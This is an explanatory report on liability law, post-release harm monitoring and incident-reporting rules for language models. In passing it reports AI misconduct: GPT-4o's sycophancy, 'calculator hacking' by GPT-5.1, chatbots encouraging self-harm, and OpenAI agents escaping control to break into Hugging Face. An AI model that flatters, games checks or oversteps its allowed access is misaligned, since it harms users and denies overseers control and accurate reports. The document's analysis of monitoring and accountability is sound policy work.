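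In California, a jury can find a design defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the risks of the design outweighed its benefits. Under the second test, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the benefits were greater. This helps plaintiffs who can't examine a model themselves. In warning claims, the company is liable only for dangers that people knew about or could have discovered when it sold the product, so foreseeability matters even under strict liability.

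Liability rules also affect how widely a company sells a product. Suppose the developer earns $1,500 from each clinic after paying for the imperfect filter. Under negligence it would sign up as many clinics as possible, even though each one costs victims $2,000 on average. Under strict liability it would lose $500 per clinic, so it would have to raise its price, improve the filter or stop selling. That is an advantage if $1,500 reflects most of the chatbot's value, but if patients gain much more than the clinics pay, strict liability could drive a useful product off the market.

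### When nobody knows the probability

A $5,000 filter that would prevent a $1 million harm is worth buying if the chance of that harm exceeds 0.5%. If experts' estimates range from 0.1% to 2%, a plaintiff may be unable to prove that omitting the filter was negligent. A court applying strict liability doesn't need to know the probability. The company pays for the harm whether or not it was negligent, so it has a reason to find out how likely the harm is.

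Suppose the chance of harm is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, and a test would show which. Under strict liability, a developer that doesn't test would buy the filter for $5,000. If it tests and finds the lower risk, it can skip the filter and expect to pay $1,000 in damages. If it finds the higher risk, it buys the filter. Not counting the price of the test, testing lowers its average cost from $5,000 to $3,000, so it should be willing to pay up to $2,000 for the test.

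If a company is liable only for ignoring dangers it actually knew about, it saves money by not running the test. Testing means it has to buy the filter half the time, for an expected cost of $2,500 plus the price of the test. If it skips the test, it buys no filter and pays nothing, but victims bear an expected loss of $10,000.

In Rane's foreseeability paradox, people can't predict by instinct how an AI system will go wrong, and the companies that could find out have the least incentive to look. Negligence law partly addresses this by holding companies to what they should have known, so failing to test can itself be a breach. But the plaintiff must then prove that a reasonable developer would have run a particular test and that the test would have revealed the danger, which is hard without access to the model.

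Rane proposes that regulators and courts start from four presumptions. Regulators should assume that people will mistakenly credit AI systems with human-like understanding, and that developers need incentives to test for safety and share what they find. Courts should presume that AI behaves differently from people and less predictably, and that nobody should use it for decisions that could seriously harm someone. A developer could rebut the courts' presumptions by providing:

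- published studies of the full range of the model's behaviour, including how it is likely to fail with ordinary users;
- independent tests on a representative sample of actual uses;
- data and code that let others check those tests, if necessary under confidential conditions;
- a review whenever somebody wants to use the model for a new purpose.

Rane compares this with *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), an old rule that applies when the defendant controlled whatever caused the injury. The defendant then has to answer an inference of negligence, because it is better placed than the plaintiff to know what happened.

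Rane's list suits a hiring tool better than a general chatbot. Users give a chatbot new purposes every day, so no one can review each one, and the developer can't just keep it away from dangerous decisions. Independent testers would also struggle to get a representative sample of its uses, since the best evidence is private conversations. The main developers' system cards include some of their tests of how a model could go wrong, so Rane also overstates the secrecy when she writes that they publish none.

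### Does liability punish testing?

The strongest objection to basing liability on knowledge is that a company's own tests can become evidence against it. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) warns that even defendants who win may first have to hand over material on design decisions, internal testing and risk assessments. Before the GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI had discussed sycophancy and written a rule against it. A plaintiff can use both facts, whereas a company that had never considered the problem would have left no such evidence.

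Rane proposes making disclosure compulsory, as the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 partly do, so that companies can't protect themselves by keeping quiet. Her presumptions would also expose a developer to liability if it doesn't test. In the example, a developer that didn't know the risk might still have to pay. If the presumption made it liable for the whole $10,000, the test would again be worth up to $2,000.

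This works well for tests that a regulator knows to require, but less well for open-ended searches, such as the automated audit that OpenAI later showed would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. Nobody could have required a test for calculator hacking by name, and a company that has to publish whatever it finds may decide not to look. Rane would allow safe harbours, which protect a company that volunteers information, only in low-risk or extraordinary cases. A wider safe harbour could protect companies that promptly report an unexpected danger and fix it, but leave them liable if they report it and do nothing.

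### When the firm cannot pay

Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can lose. If the developer in the example has assets of $300,000, a 1% chance of losing everything costs it $3,000 on average, which is less than the $5,000 filter, so it will skip the filter under either negligence or strict liability. Compulsory insurance could help, since an insurer covering the full $1 million would charge at least $10,000 for a chatbot without a filter and much less for one with a filter. But insurers need some idea of the probability of harm, and their funds are limited too.

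No company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should use punitive damages, which are money a defendant pays beyond the plaintiff's loss, to make AI companies pay for the risk of such a catastrophe before it happens. Courts would add these damages when a company causes a smaller harm that it can pay for, through the same sort of failure that could have caused a catastrophe.

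If *p* is the probability of the smaller harm, *q* the probability of the catastrophe and *D* the catastrophe's cost, the extra award is

*q* × *D* / *p*.

Suppose the medical chatbot's developer also has a model with a 1% chance of causing a $1 million harm and a one-in-100-million chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The catastrophe adds $10,000 to the expected loss. Dividing this by 1% gives an extra award of $1 million, so if the smaller harm occurs, the developer pays $2 million in total. Before release, its expected liability is $20,000 instead of $10,000, so it would be willing to buy a $15,000 safeguard that prevents both harms.

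The method is hard to apply because nobody knows *q*. If the true chance of a catastrophe is one in 10 billion, the extra award should be $10,000, and if it is one in a million, the award should be $100 million. In Righetti's estimates of the risk of a deliberate epidemic, the top of each range was at least 70 times the bottom, and a jury would have less time and expertise. The method also gives no extra deterrence against a catastrophe if no smaller harms come first, or if those harms never reach court.

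Existing American law is another obstacle. Courts generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil wants them available even when the conduct was neither. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court held that few awards exceeding nine times the compensation would be constitutional. An extra $100 million on a $1 million harm is 100 times the compensation. Weil's argument is most persuasive for failures that clearly could have been much worse, such as an agent escaping from a test, but even then courts would largely be guessing at the size of the award.

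### The American cases

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, OpenAI was not held liable even though it could foresee the kind of error involved. A journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it falsely described the radio host Mark Walters as a defendant accused of embezzlement. Walters sued for defamation, and in May 2025 a Georgia trial court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. OpenAI knew that ChatGPT made false statements, since it warned users about them. But the journalist had not believed the story, Walters could not show any loss, and the court did not accept that releasing a chatbot known to make errors was negligent in itself.

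In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had formed an intense emotional relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. According to K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026), companies in these cases tend to describe a chatbot's replies as expression, while plaintiffs focus on guardrails, default settings and marketing to frame the case as one about a product. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) reports that Character Technologies argued the First Amendment barred the claims. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to treat the output as protected speech at that stage and let most of the case proceed.

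The court dismissed Garcia's case before a verdict in January 2026, after the parties agreed to settle. It gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The companies had agreed in principle to settle several such suits (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). Other courts can consider the judge's reasoning but don't have to follow it.

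*Raine v. OpenAI* is still open. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT advised him on suicide and offered to help draft a note, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). MLex's *California litigation over chatbot safety (US)* lists among their claims strict liability and negligence for defective design and failure to warn.

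OpenAI's defence focuses on causation. It told the court that ChatGPT had directed Adam Raine more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had reported having suicidal thoughts years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also argues that he misused the product. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI had ignored evidence that it rushed GPT-4o to market without full testing, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* reports.

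Misuse is a weaker defence when a company could have expected it, and it is hard to call a distressed teenager's questions about suicide unexpected. Causation is more uncertain, because the transcripts of Adam Raine's conversations with ChatGPT can't establish what he would have done without it.

The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) joined *Raine* with 11 other ChatGPT cases in February and paused them all until a trial judge was appointed. OpenAI supported joining the cases, while the Raines opposed it. The group later grew to 19 cases, according to Lanier Law Firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*. Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) describes four more suits that lawyers filed in October and expected to join the group. The Daily Journal (2026)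 reports that a judge refused in April to halt *Lyons v. OpenAI*, a separate federal case, so it can proceed alongside them.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and Florida had sued in June. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the October suits mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. A state that sues over misleading claims may not have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death, which would avoid the hardest part of *Raine*. Iowa has a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, which could matter for harms that happen before release.

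### The European rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly includes software, and therefore AI systems. People can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data they don't use professionally. They must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between the two, but not negligence.

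The directive also reduces the advantage developers have from knowing more about their models than claimants do. A claimant with a plausible case can ask a court to order the company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. These rules resemble Rane's presumptions, though they apply after a harm and don't require companies to publish anything in advance.

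Companies can defend themselves by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless a member state has removed this defence. The standard is what anyone could have known, so a company gains nothing by not testing. A developer might have been able to use the defence for emergent misalignment before 2025, but could hardly use it for wrong medical advice. Developers generally remain responsible for defects that arise while they still control the product, including through updates.

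Wrong medical advice raises a further problem because the directive's introductory text excludes information from the definition of a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a skin reaction, but the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. Because the directive covers software, a court could treat a chatbot's dangerous advice as a software defect, or it could treat the advice as information, like the newspaper column.

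In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove in negligence claims that a company's fault had led to an AI system's harmful output. In February 2025, the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it later did so. Someone who suffers discrimination, a damaged reputation or purely financial loss therefore has to rely mostly on other laws, including national rules on fault.

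### Dividing the bill

Chaturvedi and colleagues add a role between the developer and the deployer, that of the integrator, who connects a model to documents, tools and instructions. The deployer then decides how people will use the result. If a model gives wrong drug doses in every product built on it, the developer is the obvious defendant. The obvious defendant is the integrator if the model is sound but the integrator connected it to an outdated drug list. A clinic that ignores an instruction to have a pharmacist check the doses may be responsible as well.

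Deployers can't avoid responsibility by blaming their chatbots. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a customer after its website chatbot gave him wrong information about refunds. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Rane points out that if an AI system were treated as a separate legal person, people could blame it but would have no way to punish it.

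Users may bear part of the loss too. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, Tesla argued that a driver using its Autopilot system should have paid attention and prevented a fatal crash. In 2025, the jury accepted much of that argument, placing 67% of the fault on the driver and 33% on Tesla, though Rane presents the $329 million verdict as a rejection of it. Tesla's share of the damages still came to about $243 million, mostly because the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against the company.

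Suppose a jury finds a developer 30% responsible for a $1 million injury, the deployer 50% and the injured user 20%. In many places the user can recover $800,000. If the deployer is bankrupt, the user gets only $300,000 where each defendant pays just its own share. Where each is liable for the full amount, as under the EU directive, the developer pays all $800,000 and can try to recover the deployer's share. Large developers therefore have reason to care about the finances and safety practices of the companies that build on their models.

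## How are harms noticed after release?

A court can consider a harm only after somebody has connected it to a language model. In *Raine*, the evidence includes transcripts of the teenager's conversations with ChatGPT. The connection is harder to make in other cases. A patient who takes the wrong dose may not tell the doctor where the advice came from, and someone who loses money to a fraudulent email can't tell whether a model wrote it. Developers, users, journalists and researchers each notice only some of the harms.

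### Classifiers on live traffic

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can check conversations as they happen. It usually does this with classifiers, programs that score each conversation for signs of a problem specified in advance, such as a request for malware. Classifiers are fast enough to check every conversation, but when a harm is rare, most of their alarms are false. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of a million conversations, it flags 90 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so more than 99% of its alarms are false.

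In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) checked Anthropic's classifiers against a Claude model's ratings of how concerning a sample of real conversations was. The two methods mostly agreed about which groups of conversations were concerning (correlation 0.71). But the classifiers wrongly flagged Dungeons & Dragons characters' combat statistics and requests for help with CVs. They often missed sexually explicit text when users asked for a translation, and they flagged only 31% of the conversations in a group about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. The researchers treated the Claude model's ratings as correct, so this check couldn't reveal anything that both methods missed.

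*RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collected publicly reported chatbot failures, tested whether current filters and moderation systems would have prevented them, and found a significant gap in protection. The sample overrepresents failures that are hard for filters to catch, since a failure becomes public only after some safeguard has missed it, but these are also the failures a company most wants its filters to stop.

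Even a perfect classifier would have access only to the conversation. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) describes detectors for replies that may endanger a user's mental health. It states that the detectors find patterns in a model's behaviour, and that only studies that follow users over time could establish which patterns lead to harm.

### Clio and group analysis

Some abuse is invisible in any single conversation. Anthropic once found many accounts asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was allowed, but the accounts were part of an automated network producing spam, so Anthropic removed them. It found the network with Clio, a system that groups similar conversations so that staff can look for patterns without reading the originals.

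Clio first has a model summarise each conversation and leave out private details. It groups the summaries by meaning, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Clio then discards groups that come from too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes any description that still contains private information. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right category. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

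Clio lets Anthropic's staff look for problems without naming them first, so the company used Clio when it first let Claude operate a computer and again before the 2024 US elections. OpenAI's automated audit of GPT-5.4 conversations had a similar purpose, but it searched for misbehaviour by the model, while Clio mostly shows what people ask for.

Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio can't prove a behaviour is absent and isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. It can also miss harmful patterns that recur but are rare. Suppose Clio discards groups of fewer than 50 conversations, and a harmful pattern occurs once in 100,000. A sample of a million conversations would contain about ten examples, so Clio would discard the group. The company would need about five million conversations to expect 50 examples. That would cost only about $2,400, but Clio would also have to put all 50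 in the same group.

### Complaints, journalists and courts

Users can report what happened after a conversation ended, which no classifier can observe. One complaint that a chatbot has become too flattering may be a matter of taste, but 500 in the two days after an update would be good evidence of a fault. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) proposes that people send their experiences to a common system that looks for patterns, like those that already exist for vaccines and aviation.

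Complaints reveal harms best when users dislike what the model did. People who enjoy flattery give it a thumbs-up, and someone whose delusions a chatbot has encouraged may think it is the only one who understands them. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), a paper on what the press calls AI psychosis, recommends that families be able to report too. It is harder to collect reports from third parties who never used the product, because they may not have an account or know which company to contact.

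Journalists can investigate a harm that a company would rather keep quiet, but they need a source and a story that readers will care about. Courts can force a company to hand over internal documents, so they are the best way to learn what it knew. But they hear only from people with a serious loss, a lawyer and a plausible defendant, often years after the harm. A settlement like the one in *Garcia* may also end a case before the evidence becomes public.

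### What reaches an incident database

Public databases collect these scattered reports. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) compares the two best known. The AI Incident Database had 1,460 incidents in spring 2026. Volunteers submit most of its material, mainly news articles, and human editors sort it. The OECD's monitor had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, which language models pick out from incoming news. It is larger partly because it groups articles only within a four-day window, so a follow-up story a month later can be counted as a new incident.

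To enter either database, a harm has to pass six filters. Someone must detect it, recognise that AI was involved, record it and report it. Then the database must pick up the report, and the event must fit its definition. The chances of passing each filter multiply. If a dramatic failure by a famous chatbot has an 80% chance at each filter, it has a 26% chance of being in the database. A harm with a 30% chance at each filter has a 0.07% chance of being there, about 360 times lower.

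Incident databases built from news reports are less likely to record harms that are slow, technical or far from the English-language press. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) points out that these databases favour emotive stories with measurable harm and can take months to add a report. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) warns that they over-represent large AI companies in the English-speaking world. The entries also contain little detail. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes a case in which a chatbot insulted minority groups and a database gave the cause as "distributional bias". That label helps with counting incidents, but an engineer couldn't use it to find the fault.

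Trends are also hard to interpret, because journalists report more incidents when AI is in the news and fewer once it becomes routine. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which tries to build an incident index for insurers, suggests that growing under-reporting is probably much the larger effect. It also notes that companies' own disclosures depend on how much they spend on detection, so a rising count may reflect better monitoring.

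Mengesha and colleagues tried to distinguish an increase in harm from an increase in use among American users who discuss suicide or self-harm with chatbots. The database rows below count only individual cases.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 6 |
| Cases in the OECD monitor, without duplicates | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated conversations on the subject | 4 million | 12 million |
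| Estimated conversations in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with such a reply | 60% | 33% |

The databases suggest a growing problem, but the estimates suggest that chatbots were giving better replies and that use grew so fast that the number of bad ones still rose. When the researchers ran simulations to allow for uncertainty, 59% supported this interpretation, 10% suggested that chatbots had become more harmful per conversation, and 32% showed a trend too weak to classify.

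The totals in the millions are much less reliable than the trend. Mengesha and colleagues took the share of bad replies from OpenAI's tests on "challenging" conversations, and such tests can greatly overstate the rate in ordinary use, as they did for harassment. Dividing six cases by four million also wouldn't give an under-reporting rate, because the cases are mainly people who came to harm and the four million are replies, most of which presumably led to no injury.

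### How drug safety does it

Medicines regulators have the same difficulty. If a medicine causes a dangerous reaction in one patient in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 patients has a 26% chance of including at least one case. Regulators therefore collect spontaneous reports once the medicine is on sale. A doctor, pharmacist or patient who suspects a reaction can report it without proving that the medicine caused it. In Britain these reports go to the Yellow Card scheme.

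Most adverse drug reactions go unreported. Researchers measure the gap by searching intensively for reactions, for example by following every patient on a ward, and then checking how many were reported. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries and found that a median of 94% of reactions went unreported. In half of the studies, the figure was between 82% and 98%. Severe reactions often go unreported too. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction, in which the national programme had received reports of only 4% of 674 cases.

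A count of reports is a poor guide to the number of people harmed. If 94% of reactions go unreported, 100 reports represent about 1,700 reactions. The same number of reports represents about 560 reactions if 82% go unreported, and 5,000 if 98% do.

Regulators get around this partly by comparing reports with other reports, which is called disproportionality analysis. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, developed one version with Yellow Card data. Suppose a regulator has these reports:

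| | Liver injury | Any other reaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine A | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
| All other medicines | 2,000 | 198,000 | 200,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio is

PRR = (30 / 1,000) ÷ (2,000 / 200,000) = 3% ÷ 1% = 3.

The share of reports that mention liver injury is three times as large for medicine A as for other medicines. If doctors report only one in 20 reactions, regardless of the medicine or the type of reaction, every number in the table shrinks by the same factor and the ratio is still 3. A common rule is to investigate when the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and chance is an unlikely explanation.

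Regulators treat a high ratio as a reason to begin a proper study. The ratio doesn't mean that A triples the risk of liver injury, and uneven reporting can distort it. If a newspaper story about A leads doctors to report twice as many liver injuries, the ratio rises to 5.8 even though the medicine hasn't changed.

### What AI lacks

The method would be attractive for chatbots because it doesn't require a count of users. A regulator could check whether emotional dependence makes up an unusually large share of complaints about one product. However, chatbots lack three things that drug safety monitoring can usually rely on.

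The most damaging gap is the lack of a standard vocabulary. Drug regulators code reactions with a shared medical dictionary, but Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US standards institute NIST, found that AI incident databases each use their own criteria. Suppose medicine A in the table were a chatbot, and the harm were dependence instead of liver injury. If its 30 reports were spread evenly over "dependence", "attachment" and "overuse", while reports about its rivals all used "dependence", the ratio for dependence would fall from 3 to 1 and the warning would disappear.

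The product also keeps changing. Batches of a drug are meant to be identical, but "ChatGPT" refers to different models in different months, with different instructions and filters. OpenAI began withdrawing the sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days. If reports from that week are pooled with a year of others under one product name, they may be too few to affect the ratio. Developers could largely solve this by automatically attaching the model version to each complaint.

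A regulator needs the number of users to calculate the rate of a harm. In *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*, Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022) could calculate adverse reactions per 10,000 daily doses of eye drops because the manufacturer knew how many doses it had sold. AI developers know how many people use their own services, but Mengesha and colleagues found that for most kinds of harm, nobody publishes how many people are exposed.

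Some researchers want to adapt the drug system anyway. *An Echo Chamber of One* proposes extending the Yellow Card scheme to mental health harms from AI, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends a government-run system that takes reports from both developers and users. Psychiatry is a sensible place to start because clinicians can ask their patients about chatbots. Elsewhere, people often use language models with no professional involved, so under-reporting could be even worse than for medicines.

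### Slow harms

Dependence on a chatbot, or the gradual loss of a skill, may never produce an event that anyone would report. Suppose heavy use raises the share of people who become seriously isolated each year from 2% to 3%. Among 100 million heavy users, three million would become isolated instead of two million, but none of the three million could know whether they would have become isolated anyway.

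Only a comparison between groups can reveal such an effect. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) suggests monitoring use separately by age group, because long sessions might show healthy interest in adults and unhealthy attachment in teenagers. That would help developers decide where to look, but session length still measures only use. Most existing surveys have the same limit. Mengesha and colleagues cite one from October 2025 in which 35% of American adults under 50 used AI at least weekly for mental health support, but it doesn't show whether this helped or harmed them.

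Researchers would need to recruit people before they become heavy users, then measure their loneliness and wellbeing repeatedly for years. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 2% to 3%, they would need about 3,800 people in each group. Loneliness may also lead people to use chatbots, and statistical adjustment helps only with differences that the researchers have measured. A stronger study would randomly assign some volunteers to cut down on their chatbot use.

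Loss of skill is easier to test. Each year, an employer could have staff do the same kind of task without AI and compare those who normally use it with those who don't. In both kinds of study, the chatbots would change several times before the results came in, so the findings would apply to years of chatbot use in general and be weak evidence about any one model.

### Out of the developer's sight

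The company's own channels all depend on seeing the conversations. It can't see them with an open-weight model, and it may see little of what its business customers do. Some of these customers have zero-retention agreements, under which the company doesn't keep their conversations, and Anthropic excludes such customers from Clio even in safety investigations. Rao and colleagues add that employees often use personal accounts for work, which hides the use from their employers too.

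The Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University argued in October 2026 that these gaps are becoming more dangerous. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) responds to New York's RAISE Act, which covers only developers that spend very large amounts on training. Matias and Zhang point out that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026. They were particularly worried by a demonstration at the University of Toronto in June, in which openly available models powered a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread. A company that had published such a model would have no way to notice that it was being used in a worm.

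Matias and Zhang want the rules to be based on what an agent can do and where it runs, as well as what its model cost to train. They want reports from the whole supply chain, including companies that build on a model and those that deploy the result. They also want cheap reporting and strong conflict-of-interest rules, because the law gives some companies reasons to avoid reporting.

Matias and Zhang's case is strongest for open-weight models, where requiring only the developer to report would miss events the developer never sees. Their system would work less well against deliberate misuse, since a fraudster running a model at home won't file a report. Reports would have to come from victims, banks and internet platforms, who often can't tell which model was involved. The OECD has published definitions and a reporting framework for AI incidents, although Matias and Zhang write that no standards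 exist. The problem is more that nobody has to use them.

Closing these gaps would require people to give up some privacy. When Anthropic uses Clio to catch abuse, it drops the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can link the results to individual accounts, which they need to do to ban anyone. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from Clio-type summaries, illustrates that even the more private version carries some risk. *An Echo Chamber of One* suggests secure conversation logs that investigators could consult after a serious event, as they would an aircraft's flight recorder. These logs would be more personal than a flight recorder's technical data and cockpit sound, because they would include what people tell a chatbot about their health and their marriages.

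### Outside testers

Independent researchers can look for problems that a company has overlooked or would rather not find, but how much they can find depends on their access. Rao and colleagues describe an exercise in which several teams tried to find a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on seeing samples of the training data, and the team without those samples failed. Most outside researchers have only the chat window or paid API access available to any customer, and sometimes public collections of old conversations.

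*Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) argued that outside testers also need to be independent. A developer that chooses the testers, pays them, sets their questions or controls publication can steer the result without falsifying anything.

Testers need legal protection too. Looking for harmful answers usually means trying to defeat a model's safeguards. Developers' terms of use generally forbid this, so a researcher who does it without permission may lose their account. Anderljung and colleagues called for safe harbours that would protect good-faith testers from liability and retaliation. In 2024 more than 100 researchers signed an open letter asking AI companies for the same protection. Since 2022, American prosecutors have been instructed not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing or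 closing an account, and it is unclear how far it covers testing for bias or bad medical advice.

Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, give testers permission and a reason to look, but they reveal only the flaws a company has agreed to pay for. OpenAI's programme covered security holes when it opened in 2023 but excluded harmful or false answers, which are hard to fix one at a time. In 2024, Anthropic invited some testers to search for jailbreaks that would defeat its safeguards across many topics. Neither arrangement suits a slow harm such as dependence, which no tester could demonstrate in a short session.

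Someone who finds a problem may not know where to report it. A participant in the 2025 workshops behind Rao's report asked, "Where do I report model behavior vs traditional security vulnerabilities?" Rao and colleagues cite earlier work by Shayne Longpre and others that found no central body to receive such reports. Several companies may build on the same model or share the same weakness, so a researcher who tells only one of them may leave the others exposed.

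## What must developers report, and what follows a report?

California has required developers of the most powerful models to report certain safety incidents since January 2026. But when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that July, state officials said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI did notify authorities in the European Union, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Both outcomes depend largely on the wording of a few phrases in the respective rules.

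### Three sets of rules

The table compares the EU's rules with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The California definitions come from *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill as amended that September. The California reporting rules come from the SB 53 text on Counsel Stack, a legal website. For New York, the State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* gives the deadline, and a later Senate bill restates the penalties. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires reports "without undue delay". The specific deadlines come from a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed.

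| | EU: Article 55 and the code | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Who must report | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Developers of frontier models |
| What counts | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law; under the code, serious cybersecurity breaches | Death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer | Critical safety incidents, with California's definition of catastrophic risk |
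| Deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Recipient | The EU's AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Publicity | No general duty to publish | Reports exempt from public-records requests; yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | Yearly report on AI safety |
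| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that it covers models that bring in more than $500 million a year. According to the Illinois Senate Democrats, developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency agency and attorney general, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent. Unlike California's law, the Illinois law requires independent audits. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's.

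The EU has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of these systems to collect evidence about how they perform after sale. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to national authorities within 15 days, or sooner for deaths and disruption of critical infrastructure. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The proposal didn't change the timetable for Article 55, so it didn't affect what developers of general-purpose models had to report in July 2026.

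The American state laws cover disasters and leave out most of the harms that language models have caused so far. A single death after a long conversation with a chatbot, as alleged in *Raine*, would probably not be reportable in California, because nobody lost control of the model and one death is far below the catastrophic level. The EU's definition includes any death that an AI system directly or indirectly leads to, so the same case might be reportable there within ten days. None of these laws requires a developer to report that its model invented a court case.

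### Why the break-in fell below California's threshold

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without authorisation, or changes or removes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
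4. The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it doesn't count.

SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but the break-in is not known to have injured anyone. The second category does not cover the break-in either, because a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident.

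The fourth category is the easiest to argue for, because it doesn't require an injury. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability, not trying to make them deceive it, so the exception for tests might not apply. But getting past a barrier isn't obviously deception, and the state would still have to connect the behaviour to a higher risk of a disaster on the $1 billion scale. The office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, considers it unclear whether the incident was reportable, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026).

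California's legislature chose this high threshold deliberately. The committee's analysis lists changes that lawmakers made in 2025 to satisfy opponents, one of which limited some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm. Without the words "causing death or bodily injury", the third category would have covered the break-in. Happening inside the company would not have excluded it, since a California report must state whether the incident involved internal use of a model.

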